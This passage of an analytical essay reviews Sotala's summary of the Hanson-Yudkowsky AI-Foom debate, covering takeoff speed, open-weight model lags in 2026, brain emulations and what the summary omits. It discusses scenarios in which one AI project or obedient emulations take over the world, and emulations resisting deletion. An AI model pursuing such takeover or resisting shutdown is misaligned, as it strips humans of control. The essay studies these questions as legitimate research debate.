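| Was Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Systems that learn from data far surpassed it |
| Would AI or emulation come first? | AI | Probably emulation | AI advanced much faster |
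| Could developers share improvements? | With great difficulty | Yes | Most adopted the same basic design, the transformer |
| Did AI need huge computing power? | Probably not | More than Yudkowsky thought | Progress depended heavily on it |
| Did AI need human knowledge? | Not much, with the right architecture | A great deal | The evidence is mixed |

Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop from 2008, or maybe even 1996, had enough computing power to run a mind about as smart as a human. On human knowledge, he later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the game of Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that a narrow tool was weak evidence. Language models are far more general, and they learn from a vast amount of human writing.

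*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that the importance of computing power and data fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson did not foresee deep learning either. It also argues that the case for a few decisive insights is weak. One argument for such insights was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. The post deliberately selects Yudkowsky's bad predictions, so it cannot show how good his record is overall, but its point about computing power does not depend on that selection.

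Yudkowsky's defenders think the same history looks more like his powerful architecture than Hanson's large collection of hand-entered knowledge. A simple, general design that takes a few dozen lines of code can now learn to translate, write programs and recognise images, and it has replaced many systems that specialists built for one task each. In 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much earlier than he had argued to Hanson, and took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments. He was also wrong about the source of progress, since much of it came from greater resources, which he had ranked below efficiency.

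Hanson was also only partly right about sharing. Developers easily borrow each other's designs and can connect a language model to an image model. But they cannot simply copy facts from one language model to another if different companies trained the two from scratch. Engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their *weights*, the numbers that store what they have learned, but this generally works only if the networks shared their early training. Yudkowsky's story about the apple describes this problem fairly well.

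Some still defend the idea of a sudden local takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that someone will eventually discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and a design compact enough to fit in the genome. He guessed that an AI built on this core might need only one gaming graphics card to train to human level, and that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. The takeoff could therefore be local even without recursive self-improvement.

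If Byrnes is right, we can learn little about how a takeoff will go from the history of language models, because he expects a different kind of AI to cause it. That also makes his view hard to test in advance. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable. His argument requires language models to stall before reaching superintelligence, and their recent success at research tasks is evidence against that, though not decisive.

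### How far ahead are the leaders in 2026?

No developer of language models has a long public lead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied just below them.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are some months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. All these gaps are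 shorter than the year that Hanson allowed the leading emulation project.

*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten a lead further. Hobbyists used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA without access to GPT-4's weights. Models can thus learn from each other through ordinary text, even if their concepts are incompatible in the way Yudkowsky described. Distillation is also an example of what Hanson called "info leaks", one of fifteen factors he listed that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. But rivals can distil only a model whose outputs they can get, so a company that kept its best model for its own research would leak much less.

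A lead of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate, based on METR's data, that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every month, the same 4.4-month gap would mean tasks about 21 times as long. Hanson's argument about generations assumes that a lead lasts a fixed number of doublings, so followers speed up along with the leaders. If followers instead need a fixed number of months to catch up, a modest lead today could become much larger during a takeoff.

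## What does the summary leave out, and how well does it serve as an introduction?

Sotala cut about 500 pages to 57, leaving out most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. His chapter has few outright errors when checked against the posts in their ebook. The omissions matter more, and one of them changes what the argument seems to be about.

### Small changes

Hanson's post "Setting the Stage" (18 November 2008) lists seven points on which he and Yudkowsky agree. Sotala lists six. He leaves out a point that nothing later in the debate depends on: many people say silly things about machine intelligence, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.

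Sotala also removed Hanson's hedges. Hanson wrote that the two of them "seem to agree" on the list, and that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%" that one AI will suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. In the chapter, Hanson "establishes" the agreements and Yudkowsky "puts the probability at more than 10%". The figure was Hanson's guess at Yudkowsky's view, made six days into the exchange, before Yudkowsky had set out his theory. Yudkowsky commented under the post without disputing the number, so it may be about right, but he didn't confirm it.

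Sotala's figures for the race between emulation projects don't add up because of another slip. He says ems think a thousand times as fast as people, but in the original post, "Total Nano Domination", they think ten thousand times as fast. At that speed, an hour gives an em about 14 months of thinking, and a one-day lead gives 27 years instead of less than three. Sotala explains that the example illustrates how unstable such races could be, but he leaves out Yudkowsky's comment that he did not really believe in this future, since he expected someone to use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI first.

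### A week or two years

The summary's most serious omission is Yudkowsky's own qualification of his argument about speed. Sotala reports his argument that a takeoff would last less than a week or more than a century, which Yudkowsky himself had called "a pretty naive version" of the story. Two days after making that argument, Yudkowsky wrote in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions, that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if a foom took two years. Two years, or about 10¹⁷ consecutive processor operations, is in the middle of the range between a week and a century, which he had just called too narrow a target to be likely.

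Yudkowsky made a similar correction in the comments on Hanson's post "What Core Argument?". Hanson had understood him to mean that an AI's abilities would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which Hanson counted as sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps for the very end of the process. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Sotala left this exchange out, although he took the last exchange in his chapter, about flaws in human thinking, from the same comments.

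Sotala had some reason to feature the one-week figure, since Yudkowsky defended it in two posts. But leaving out the two-year figure changes the apparent crux, the question whose answer would change a disputant's conclusion. Readers who find one week absurd have refuted very little if Yudkowsky's argument also works with two years, though the chapter makes it seem that they have refuted him. With two years, the question becomes whether one project could stay ahead of everyone else for that long without interference. Hanson saw this immediately and replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

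Hanson expected very fast change too. In "Wrapping Up" he suggested watching for a transition of several years to a world growth rate 100 to 1,000 times faster. In another comment he guessed that the economy would then double every week to month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. Both men could therefore accept that the world might be transformed within a few years, and still disagree about whether one AI or the whole economy would transform it. Sotala reports that Hanson thought locality was the main sticking point. But because the summary omits the two-year foom, a reader cannot see how much of Yudkowsky's case also rested on locality.

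The longer timescale also makes Yudkowsky's conclusion harder to defend. Yudkowsky himself remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson thought the leader in emulation would be at most about a year ahead, and rivals can copy a great deal in two years.

### The guest posts

Sotala never mentions Carl Shulman or James Miller, whose three guest posts all deal with brain emulations (ems). In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman argued that ems could produce a sudden takeoff without any hand-coded AI. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, only computing hardware limits the size of an emulation project's research staff. A government could then give the project a large share of the country's server farms, and millions of ems could take over work that a few thousand people had been doing.

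Shulman expressed this as *ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*(*s*). Here *s* is the number of researcher-years spent improving emulations, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises with *s*. He concluded that a large increase in *h* would cause an explosion of improvement.

The equation supports only part of that conclusion. With ten times the hardware, the project makes the same series of improvements in a tenth of the time, so two years of progress takes about ten weeks. But extra hardware doesn't add improvements to the series, so if ideas run out, the project reaches that point sooner. Shulman thought plenty of ideas would remain, because the human researchers would still be making good progress when the ems took over.

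Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion" because a firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so its research is not really cheaper than anyone else's. Shulman replied that selling ems would soon reveal how to make them, so a firm might earn far more by keeping them in-house and improving them first. Miller pointed out that a rival with worse ems could still borrow money if investors expected it to succeed. Sotala's section on Hanson's emulation scenario includes no such challenge to Hanson's economic reasoning.

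Shulman's other post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", asks whether a world of competing ems would be peaceful. Competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, so any em that fell behind could no longer pay for its hardware. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, whose programming language goes out of use. Google, which owns their servers, plans to replace them with copies of Bob, who knows the new language. The owners of capital may lose everything if the Alices resist. But if the owners can make the Alices accept deletion, someone could use equally obedient ems to take over the world. Hanson later suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at death if many recent copies of them lived on. That would make the Alices less likely to rebel, but it wouldn't remove the danger of obedient ems.

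Miller expected the first em to be slow and expensive, perhaps running on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware. Everyone would then expect cheap ems to follow, and governments might spend trillions to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that everyone slow down and make ems safe, but each would gain by taking risks, whatever the other did.

### War and values

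Hanson complained that Shulman, Miller and Yudkowsky all assumed people would treat the race as a total war. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that people can see any big new technology this way, and that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because if one powerful group thinks it is in a war to the end, the others may have to act as if they are too. He asked why AI should be different from other technologies, and warned that careless talk could start the conflict.

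Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over, even by hoarding discoveries. If it is steeper, a hoarder might take over but sharing prevents this, so people's expectations matter a great deal. If there are sudden cliffs, one more discovery can give a project the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared until then. He thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

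Hanson returned to the subject in "Wrapping Up", where he wrote that most people who thought a plan to build a world-dominating AI could succeed would see it as "an act of war", however good the AI's promised values. He added that if Yudkowsky was sure, he should go ahead anyway. Sotala quotes a long passage from this post but stops just before these remarks.

The passage Sotala does quote gives a misleading idea of Friendly AI. In it, Hanson describes Yudkowsky as wanting to "design a set of robust good values" and persuade AI developers to adopt them. Yudkowsky's proposal, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*, was that the AI should work out what humanity would want after thinking everything through, and act on the wishes that fit together best. He insisted that programmers should not put their own values into the AI. Someone who reads only the chapter will probably picture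 a few programmers choosing the world's values, which is the idea Yudkowsky was trying to correct.

Hanson was not satisfied with the correction. He said the plan still expressed Yudkowsky's own preference, and that many people would resist it. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares instead of taking all of it. That is a good answer to a charge of selfishness, but Hanson was worried about how other people would react, and they can be frightened even by a fair plan.

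Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this quarrel suggests. On 15 December, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans. His only objection was that overestimating the chance of this scenario would draw attention away from other scenarios.

### Why they failed to agree

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and openly know each other's estimates. In "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky used the example of a coin to explain how real people might still disagree.

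Suppose Ann has evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1, so she says 80%. Bob hears this, adds his own evidence and says 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. If he took her evidence at full strength, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and she should move to 25% too. But if he counted her evidence as only 2 to 1, his own favours tails by just 6 to 1. Ann, who still trusts her 4 to 1, then arrives at 4 to 6, or 40%. What divides them is how far to trust Ann. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57% for this case, which doesn't follow from its own odds.)

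Sotala reports only that Hanson and Yudkowsky failed to agree, and that Yudkowsky suspected Hanson of having unstated reasons. Yudkowsky thought that arguments about who deserves more trust end in "psychoanalysis and noise". Hanson found long daily posts a bad way to clarify what each of them meant, and by 8 December Yudkowsky felt "burned on this conversation". In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström questioned whether the theorem settles much, since nobody can say which starting assumptions are correct.

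### Could a summary of the takeoff debate leave this out?

A summary limited to whether one AI could suddenly take over could reasonably skip Aumann's theorem and most of the details of coherent extrapolated volition, but Sotala's subject is wider. His introduction says the debate was about "the possibility and consequences" of an intelligence explosion, and his overview lists the "winner-take-all" framing as one of the disagreements, though he never returns to it. Even a narrower summary should have included Shulman's first post and Yudkowsky's distinction between steep progress and cliffs, since both are directly about takeoff and a paragraph on each would have been enough.

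### Hanson as the objector

The summary puts Yudkowsky's theory first, which makes Hanson look more like a critic than he was. Even in the section on Hanson's objections, Yudkowsky answers most of them. Hanson's doubt about whether evolution's efficiency stayed constant comes sixteen pages after the claim it concerns.

A good argument for this order is that Yudkowsky was making the more unusual claim, and Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how his analysis led to it. Hanson also gets about five pages, nearly uninterrupted, on emulations and past economic transitions.

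Still, Sotala gives only two sentences to Hanson's own theory that humans pulled ahead of chimps by accumulating knowledge. Hanson developed it in "Debating Yudkowsky", a post written after the live debate in 2011. He argued that culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, such as language, free hands and wide travel, and large benefits after that. This would explain a sudden human lead without a much better brain design. Because the theory is a rival explanation of Yudkowsky's favourite evidence, the summary should have done more than list it among the objections.

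### Reception and use

Readers of Sotala's draft found it easier to follow than the posts, and one of them noticed nothing important missing. Some had the originals fresh in mind, because users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, were rereading Yudkowsky's old posts in order that November. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Total Nano Domination*, reposted that chapter of the debate with a two-sentence summary. Their praise is good evidence that Sotala's arrangement helped, but weak evidence that he left out nothing important, because a detail like the two-year foom, which takes up one sentence in one post, is easy to forget.

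Häggström called the finished chapter "competent and fair" but thought it added very little, and didn't see the point of including it in the book. He had just read the whole debate, so he didn't need a summary. He also found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall, so his judgment that the chapter is fair is less reassuring than it would be from someone on Hanson's side.

LessWrong's wiki recommends the whole ebook as the best resource for most newcomers, and mentions the summary as part of it. Vinding's *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017) lists about forty items by Hanson, including the ebook and several of its posts, but not Sotala's chapter. Vinding was collecting arguments against a hard takeoff, so he had little reason to include a summary of both sides. Neither page recommends the chapter as an introduction on its own.

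### A reading order

A newcomer can repair most of the gaps with about 60 more pages from the ebook, before its long final report.

| Read | Pages | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, "Setting the Stage" | 4 | The two estimates, with Hanson's hedges |
| Sotala, "AI-Foom Debate Summary" | 57 | The main arguments, sorted by topic |
| Hanson, "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky, "What I Think, If Not Why" | 12 | The two-year foom, and how a Friendly AI would get its values |
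| Shulman's two posts | 15 | How emulations might cause a takeoff or a revolt |
| Hanson, "Total Tech Wars", and Yudkowsky, "Singletons Rule OK" | 20 | The dispute over war |
| Hanson, "Foom Debate, Again" | 6 | Hanson's later statement of his method |
| Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" | About 150 | Yudkowsky's later and more careful case |

The last two items are later than the date on Sotala's chapter. In "Foom Debate, Again", from February 2013, Hanson answers the charge that he treats the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI. He says history is a weak but useful guide. Dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, he argues, but the growth rate has risen suddenly and stayed high only three times. He therefore doubts that one new factor, an AI's ability to redesign itself, will be enough to cause a foom.

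In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", from May 2013, Yudkowsky asks how much extra thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He proposes that each side write down the returns it expects as a curve and say which curves are inconsistent with history. Häggström recommended reading this report after the debate, because it makes many of the same points more rigorously and adds new ones.
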